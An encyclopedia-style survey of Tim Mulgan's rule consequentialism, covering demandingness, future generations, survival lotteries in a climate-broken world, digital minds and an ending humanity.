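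Kaczmarek doesn't think rule consequentialists need to worry, because ending persistent global harms such as hunger would significantly improve humanity's chances of survival. One could try to reduce the risk of nuclear war by sending inspectors to Iran's nuclear facilities, or by sending food and clothing to the poorest Iranians, which might stabilise the region and would help people even if it didn't. Kaczmarek also proposes leaving the complicated calculations to institutions, so that individuals have to learn only a general rule about minimising such risks, which should be easier to teach.

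Kaczmarek cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves's worry that faster development could bring dangerous technologies sooner. He replies that the risk from a new technology depends on how well people handle the transition, and that they would handle it better in a world without hunger. He concedes that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular interventions will affect the far future.

If Mulgan is right about hunger, protecting the future and helping the present poor largely coincide, and people as a whole can expect their lives to improve. The code would still be demanding for the affluent, who would pay for it.

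### Partial compliance and the two realms

So far, we have assumed that nearly everyone accepts the code. Under partial compliance, many people don't do what it requires. Suppose a hundred affluent people could meet an urgent need by giving £1,000 each, but ninety of them give nothing. If the code requires only £1,000 from each of the other ten, nine-tenths of the need goes unmet, but if it requires them to make up the difference, each owes £10,000.

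According to Weinberg, Mulgan concludes in *Future People* that when only some people follow the rules, rule consequentialism becomes too demanding in every area except individual reproduction. She wonders why the difficulty of teaching a rule can't limit the demands here, since he often relies on it elsewhere. He could presumably say that a rule requiring people to make up for what others fail to do is also too hard to teach, but the code would then let them leave urgent needs unmet.

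Mulgan had doubted rule consequentialism from the start. In his Oxford thesis, *The Demands of Consequentialism* (also the title of his 2001 book), Mulgan (1994) imagines a woman called Affluent sitting at her desk with a chequebook. She already gives a good deal to charity, and has enough left for either another donation or her children's music lessons. She chooses the lessons. Mulgan thought it unreasonable to condemn her, and argued that no existing form of consequentialism, including Hooker's rule consequentialism, had an adequate answer to the demandingness objection.

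Mulgan's *One False Virtue of Rule Consequentialism, and One New Vice* (1996) argues that rule consequentialism is no less demanding in practice. It also criticises the theory for assuming, without defence, that the best consequences would come from everyone following the same rules. For example, things might go best if a few people devoted their lives to preventing catastrophes while everyone else followed an undemanding code. A search for the best single code would miss that arrangement. Sauchelli considers fitting rules to different people's capacities, which might help, but he admits that the resulting code could be implausibly complex.

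By 2001 Mulgan had settled on a compromise he called combined consequentialism, and *Future People* keeps its central division between a realm of reciprocity and a realm of necessity. In the realm of reciprocity, people deal with other members of their moral community, meaning autonomous agents with whom they can cooperate. Rule consequentialism governs these relations, including decisions about having children. Simple consequentialism governs the realm of necessity, which concerns the physical needs of people outside the community, including distant future generations. The reviewer of the 2001 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found Mulgan's criticisms of rival theories compelling but doubted that the combined theory succeeds.

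The division may bring back the demands that rule consequentialism was meant to avoid. If simple consequentialism governs our relations with the far future, and most of the people our actions could affect will live then, Mogensen's arithmetic seems to apply in full.

The realm of necessity may not require a 97% savings rate, because it concerns needs. Most of the savings would make rich descendants richer, and people whose needs are already met have no claim of this kind on us. It is also doubtful that a merely possible person needs to be created. We would still have to give up a lot if our consumption would leave later people without enough food or water, so how much the present generation must give up depends on how bad we expect the future to be.

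Much also depends on which realm has priority. According to the Times Higher Education review, the theory implies that the duty to pay for a child's piano lessons will generally override the duty to send the money to Oxfam, which vindicates Affluent. But if obligations within the community always came first, distant people would get only what was left after the lessons, the school trips and everything else that affluent parents do for their children. Otherwise, Mulgan needs a way to decide when distant people's needs take priority, and simple consequentialism alone would keep requiring more sacrifice.

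In his thesis, Mulgan proposed "non-proportional" accounts, which might help. In these accounts, the sacrifice that can be justified doesn't have to rise in proportion to the good at stake. Mogensen's calculation about the prerogative assumes a fixed multiplier, so it doesn't directly refute them. But any account that kept a large sacrifice optional whatever the stakes would permit someone to let humanity die out rather than make that sacrifice.

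Partial compliance also works differently between generations than it does in famine relief. Liam Murphy has argued that nobody should have to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Mogensen points out that in the savings model, full compliance produces the extreme demand, because today's savings do the most good if every later generation reinvests them. If our grandchildren are going to waste them all, there is much less reason to save. The version of rule consequentialism in *Future People* assumes that nearly everyone in each new generation accepts the code, which makes saving look as valuable as possible. Under simple consequentialism, how much we should save depends on what later generations will actually do, so, surprisingly, it might require less saving from us.

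### Accepting heavier demands

Perhaps Mulgan should accept that morality demands a lot of the present generation, which Sauchelli thinks may not be a defect in the theory. In Mulgan's later work, we have to imagine justifying our way of life to people in a broken world. It is hard to see how we could justify conspicuous consumption to them if it had helped make their food and water scarce. Mulgan expects the ideal outlook to stay fairly close to common-sense morality because it has to be teachable, but common sense may allow us to favour our own generation too much. Sauchelli adds that a theory that allows us to expose later people to catastrophe also imposes burdens, and that if we count these, it could be more demanding than one that requires sacrifices now.

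The non-identity problem complicates that last argument. Mogensen observes that the people who inherit a poorer future would not have existed in a richer one, so it is hard to say that a permissive theory burdens them unless their lives are not worth living. In 2009 Mulgan moved away from his book's emphasis on demandingness and took a related view, writing that the most serious problems for consequentialists lie where demandingness and non-identity meet. He can still say that a poorer future is a worse outcome and that a code leading to it would be worse. But this appeals to total well-being, and people who think morality is too demanding already doubt that totals can justify such large sacrifices.

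## The theory in futures of scarcity, digital minds and extinction

How much the present generation should give up depends on how future people will live, and Mulgan has spent much of his later career imagining their lives in detail. He describes a credible future, works out which moral outlook would serve the people in it, and then asks what we should teach the next generation, given that their descendants may live in that future. A future is credible, in his sense, if nobody can reasonably be confident that it won't happen. It can't depend on scientific impossibilities or on people behaving implausibly.

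In his short book *Utilitarianism* (2020), Mulgan applies this method to several futures and argues that an adequate ethic for the future must be "collective and pessimistic". Utilitarians have always held that happiness counts equally whenever it occurs, yet until recently they paid little attention to the distant future. Mulgan blames the assumptions that later people would be better off than us, that their world would resemble ours in most ways that matter morally, and that what was good for us would be good for them. A pessimistic ethic at least gives up these assumptions. Adopting it doesn't require predicting disaster, and Mulgan thinks an affluent future is still possible.

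One economic argument for discounting is that gains matter less when they go to descendants richer than us. If we give up the first assumption and expect our descendants to be poorer, the same argument implies that their gains should count for more. The discount rate matters enormously over long periods. Mulgan calculates that at 5% a year, spending a dollar now to avert a catastrophe in 500 years is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than $137 billion.

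The ethic is collective because people can avoid many future harms only by acting together. One household's emissions make almost no difference to the climate of 2300, so someone who judges one act at a time may find little to criticise. Mulgan instead evaluates what a whole generation teaches its successors. This argument isn't decisive, because a simple consequentialist could reply that a tiny chance of contributing to a great harm still counts against an act.

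Nobody knows which of these futures will arrive, and Mulgan doesn't propose a finished moral code for any of them. We also don't know which moral questions later people will find most pressing, how they will answer them, or what ultimately matters. He concludes that our main task is to help later people think creatively about the futures still ahead of them, and that we can do this only by thinking creatively ourselves and teaching our successors to do the same.

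### Property and rights when there is not enough

*Ethics for a Broken World* (2011) consists almost entirely of lectures on the philosophers of the "affluent age", given by an imaginary professor fifty or a hundred years from now in a world ruined by climate change. The people in that world are angry with us, and Stephen Nathanson, in his review of the book, quotes Mulgan's explanation from the preface: "if you broke somebody's world, how much sympathy would you expect?"

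Humans in this world live only at higher latitudes. The weather is so unpredictable that a good spell may last for days or decades, and in bad times there isn't enough food even for a minimal population. Communities therefore hold a survival lottery, an official procedure that decides who lives and who dies. Mulgan wants to show how far our ideals depend on what Rawls called favourable conditions, in which a society can meet everyone's basic needs without sacrificing basic liberties. He claims that the right principles vary with people's circumstances, which, as Nathanson points out, is different from the relativist view that morality varies with people's beliefs.

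The professor spends about fifty pages on Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends very strong rights of private property. Any such theory has to explain how someone can come to own something unowned. John Locke's answer in the seventeenth century included a condition, now called the Lockean proviso, that the person must leave enough, and as good, for others. Nozick's weaker version requires, roughly, that nobody ends up worse off than if the thing had remained free for everyone to use.

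Suppose I fence off a field where anyone could once graze animals. You lose the use of it, but private farms may produce so much more food than common land that you are better off overall. Nozick thought that markets usually compensate people in this way, but he allowed for exceptions. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes for the water, even if he acquired the waterhole fairly and did not cause the drought.

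The book's fourth lecture, *Nozick in a broken world*, applies the proviso to a world where the exception has become normal. Suppose a valley has 100 inhabitants and enough water to keep 60 of them alive (the figures are invented). If 60 people each claim enough to live on, the other 40 die. The market can't compensate them, because there is no more water to buy. The 60 claims therefore violate the proviso. Older property rights are also under threat, since a family that fenced off a spring when water was plentiful is now in the same position as the owner of the last waterhole.

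But if nobody may take any water, all 100 people die. The theory needs some legitimate way for people to acquire what they need, and Nozick lets people agree to almost any arrangement, including one that severely restricts their freedom. According to Marcus Arvan's *Justice as Fairness in a Broken World* (2014), Mulgan argues that even Nozick's libertarianism supports some kind of survival lottery. One possible reason, based on the proviso, is that people who take the water deprive everyone else of the chance to have it, while a fair lottery gives everyone a 60% chance. However, anyone who refused to take part would pose a problem for a theory based on consent.

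The proviso may also count against property today. Nathanson takes both Locke's and Nozick's versions to suggest that acquisitions are unjust if they leave too little for future people. This works better for Locke's version, which requires only that we leave enough for others, whoever they turn out to be. Nozick's version depends on whether an acquisition makes someone worse off, and it is hard to say this of most people born into a ruined world, since they would never have existed if we had consumed less.

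National territory raises the same problem on a larger scale. A northern state that closed its borders would keep the means of survival from people whose own countries had flooded or become too hot to live in. If a farmer's fence has to satisfy the proviso, it is hard to see why a border shouldn't. Mulgan's professor severely criticises nationalism, and democracy as well, because the affluent democracies had no effective way to count future people's interests and failed to act even when they knew what was coming.

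In *Utilitarianism for a broken future* (2010), a report for the Club of Amsterdam, Mulgan argues that a society that can't keep everyone alive can't recognise a universal right to subsistence. Dividing scarce water equally among 100 people wouldn't help if each share were too small to live on. At most, people can claim a right to an equal chance of an adequate share. Personal liberty would suffer too, because any inefficiency in food production means that people starve. Freedom tends to promote efficiency, but it is very unlikely to maximise the harvest in every case.

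### Would people agree to a survival lottery?

In *Rawls in a broken world* (2011), the book's fifteenth lecture, graduate students adapt Rawls's original position to their own circumstances. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will turn out to be. In the students' version, people choose between lotteries in which each ticket gives some chance of a bundle of rights, opportunities and income. One proposal is to give everyone the most valuable ticket that can be guaranteed to all, unless unequal tickets would benefit everybody.

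Another option is to let people choose their own risk. Cautious people would take a high chance of a modest life, and gamblers a lower chance of a rich one. This might produce a society of workers and aristocrats, where the aristocrats live better but die first whenever the population has to shrink. Supposedly neither group would envy the other.

Arvan objects that Rawls's parties should agree only to principles they could still accept once they knew their own position, and that someone who had drawn a losing ticket would resist. He proposes instead that people should have equal opportunities to earn scarce resources by contributing to the survival of others, so that who lives depends as far as possible on choices, talents and work. He also complains that Mulgan assumes there is no alternative to a lottery, since the student in the lecture says that only a fool would ask whether to have one.

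The student is making fun of Rawls. He finds a disciple of Rawls saying that only a fool would not want to live in a liberal democracy, and concludes that Rawls never really defended democracy but assumed it from the start. The student takes his own society's institutions for granted in the same way. It is still fair to ask for a defence of the lottery. Arvan's alternative doesn't obviously do better by his own test, because people too old or ill to contribute would have no more reason to accept death without resisting than the losers of a lottery. Rawls also regarded natural talents as a matter of luck. A stronger argument for Arvan's scheme would be that it encouraged people to grow more food, so fewer would have to die.

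### Whether our own world is already broken

Humanity can currently meet the basic needs of everyone alive. But Mulgan argues that if we count future people's needs among our needs, and future resources among our resources, there may not be enough for everyone, in which case our world is already broken. Suppose we insist on the medical investment needed for seventy years of good health, and this leaves our descendants with, at best, a reasonable chance of fifty years of moderate health. Mulgan asks how we can have a right to seventy years if they do not. He also asks whether we should accept a lottery across generations if guaranteeing our own basic needs would force later people to hold a survival lottery.

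Mulgan leaves these questions to public deliberation. They matter for his theory because they affect the lexical level, which he treats in the 2010 report as something people project onto the world when they deliberate. The level can therefore fall when resources do, and the rights that depend on it become more modest. If we teach children that an affluent standard of living is an inviolable right, they may find it very hard to give up that standard when they need to.

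Mulgan says that a tried and tested moral code is better than a new one designed by philosophers, because rules that have helped a society flourish probably promote well-being. But we tested our rules while resources were growing, so their success tells us much less about how they would work in a shrinking economy. Mulgan also accepts that changing circumstances can make established rules redundant, and that present institutions fail to protect future people. He therefore can't rely heavily on the track record of established rules to show that the best code for an uncertain future will stay close to the one we have.

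### Abundance, virtual lives and digital minds

Mulgan also considers a post-scarcity future, with enough to satisfy everyone's desires as well as their needs. In his example, taken from a novel by Charles Stross, a "cornucopia machine" rearranges air molecules into any object its owner wants. People would still come into conflict. Whoever owned the only machine could dominate everyone else, and those who already had what they wanted might see no reason to risk sharing. Some desires would also remain incompatible; for example, two people can't both be pre-eminent. People might also use their unlimited leisure to retreat into mindless virtual realities, and whether that would be bad depends on what makes a life go well.

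There are three main kinds of answer. Hedonists say that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. Preference theorists say that what matters is getting what you want, and objective list theorists that it is having certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. In ordinary life these views often agree, because people with friends and worthwhile work tend to be happy and to want both. They can come apart dramatically in the digital, virtual and predictable futures to which Mulgan extends his theory in *How should utilitarians think about the future?*

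In a virtual future, people live in simulated surroundings. A hedonist can accept this if the experiences are pleasant enough, but someone who values achievement must ask whether climbing a simulated mountain is an achievement. Nozick used a similar case, the experience machine, to argue against hedonism, and he expected most readers to refuse to plug in. Their refusal may be a poor guide for people whose real surroundings are uninhabitable.

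In a digital future, digital beings replace flesh-and-blood humans. Utilitarians define well-being without reference to species, so they can't object to this merely because the new beings aren't human. Mulgan remarks in *Utilitarianism* that if a spider could appreciate Mozart, its pleasure would count as much as ours. So would the pleasure of a digital being, but perhaps digital beings would feel nothing.

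To a hedonist, a world of unconscious digital beings would be worthless however much they accomplished. Some objective list theorists would agree, because they think achievement or knowledge improves a life only if someone experiences it. If experience isn't required, the achievements of unconscious beings have value, and enough of these achievements could outweigh the lives of conscious competitors. Mulgan does not rule this out, given how much digital beings might achieve. Many people would see this implication as a good reason to insist that experience is required.

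A generation's theory of well-being could therefore determine whether it goes ahead with an irreversible change. Mulgan says that his thinking about digital futures owes most to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who has argued that uploading your mind to a computer would be imprudent. If the copies are unconscious, one person's upload ends one conscious life, but if everyone uploads, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. Mulgan also cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far surpass human intelligence, and his own then-forthcoming paper on moral philosophy and superintelligence.

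A future in which people's actions are predictable threatens part of the argument for a liberal code. Someone who could reliably predict your choices and their results might choose better for you than you would. The claim that freedom is itself part of well-being might survive, unless predictable people aren't really free.

Mulgan also suggests that if consciousness has to include an awareness of one's own freedom, predictable beings are never truly conscious. If digital beings are predictable, every digital future would then be an unconscious one. This assumes that a predictable choice can't be free, which many philosophers deny. For example, you may know what a close friend will order for dinner without thinking that anything forces her to order it.

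In *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures* (2018), Mulgan argues that we need to leave later people the moral resources to avoid futures dominated by corporate groups with no regard for human beings. He imagines how philosophers in broken or digital futures might rethink current debates about whether corporate groups are agents. He concludes that the only position robust over time is one he calls "moralised extreme collectivism", which gives full moral personhood only to corporate groups that reliably respond to moral reasons in the right way.

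The moral condition is attractive because, if any sufficiently organised company were a full moral person, we might have to respect the claims of one that was indifferent to the people it harmed. But we tend to think that only moral persons can be blamed, so a callous company denied that status might also escape responsibility. We could still blame its directors, or dissolve it, without treating the company as a wrongdoer.

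### Having children before the end

In the ending world, humanity will go extinct in about two hundred years and can't prevent it. Several more generations could still live, so people have to decide whether to create them. Mulgan regards this as a credible future as well as a thought experiment. It would remove one source of extreme demands, because there would be no 10^16 future lives for which people could be asked to make enormous sacrifices. But in *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan argues that it challenges rule consequentialism's commitment to the freedom to have children or not.

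The Flexible Lexical Rule, which helps to explain the challenge, permits people to have a child only if they are reasonably sure that the child's life will be above the lexical level. A child born ten years before the end will die at ten, so the rule seems to forbid having it. Suppose the rule forbids all births in the last forty years. People born just before the cut-off will then never be allowed to have children, and will see schools and other institutions close behind them. If that makes a successful life impossible, the rule forbids having them too, and the cut-off has to be earlier. An earlier cut-off gives the last people longer lives, but they may grow old with nobody younger to produce food or nurse them. The rule could end humanity long before the two hundred years were up.

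The unravelling would stop if some generation could live well as the last one. But later generations might need a certain number of young people, and free choices might not produce them. Hooker's prediction that plenty of people will want children may fail among people who expect the world to end. The best code might then have to require some people to have children and others not to, contrary to the liberty intuition.

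Mulgan could respond that reproductive freedom belongs in the ideal code only when humanity's future is open-ended. But *Future People* treated the liberty intuition as decisive. If favourable conditions explain why we find that intuition so compelling, as they may explain our belief in a right to subsistence, it is less clear why a theory has to satisfy it in every possible future.

A more hopeful response is to change what people need to live well. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many of our activities would lose much of their point if humanity were about to die out, even if we lived a normal lifespan. For example, someone researching a cure that will take a century to develop depends on later people to use it. In *Philosophy for an Ending World*, Mulgan asks whether we could equip our descendants to flourish when humanity is about to die out, even if we can't imagine flourishing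 then ourselves. He argues that we should start projects lasting several generations to transform our traditions and values so that they will still make sense at humanity's end.

The lexical level depends partly on culture, so the Flexible Lexical Rule could become less restrictive if people learned to value things they could complete and enjoy within a short future. More children could then have successful lives by the standards of their own society. But Mulgan needs to distinguish a culture that has found new ways to live well from one that has merely learned to expect less. Otherwise, parents could lower the standard of success to justify having almost any child whose life was worth living.

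An outlook suited to an ending world could be dangerous in a world that might last. People who have learned to live well without successors may do less to ensure that they have any. Mulgan has to weigh this danger against the good that such an outlook would do if the end were unavoidable.
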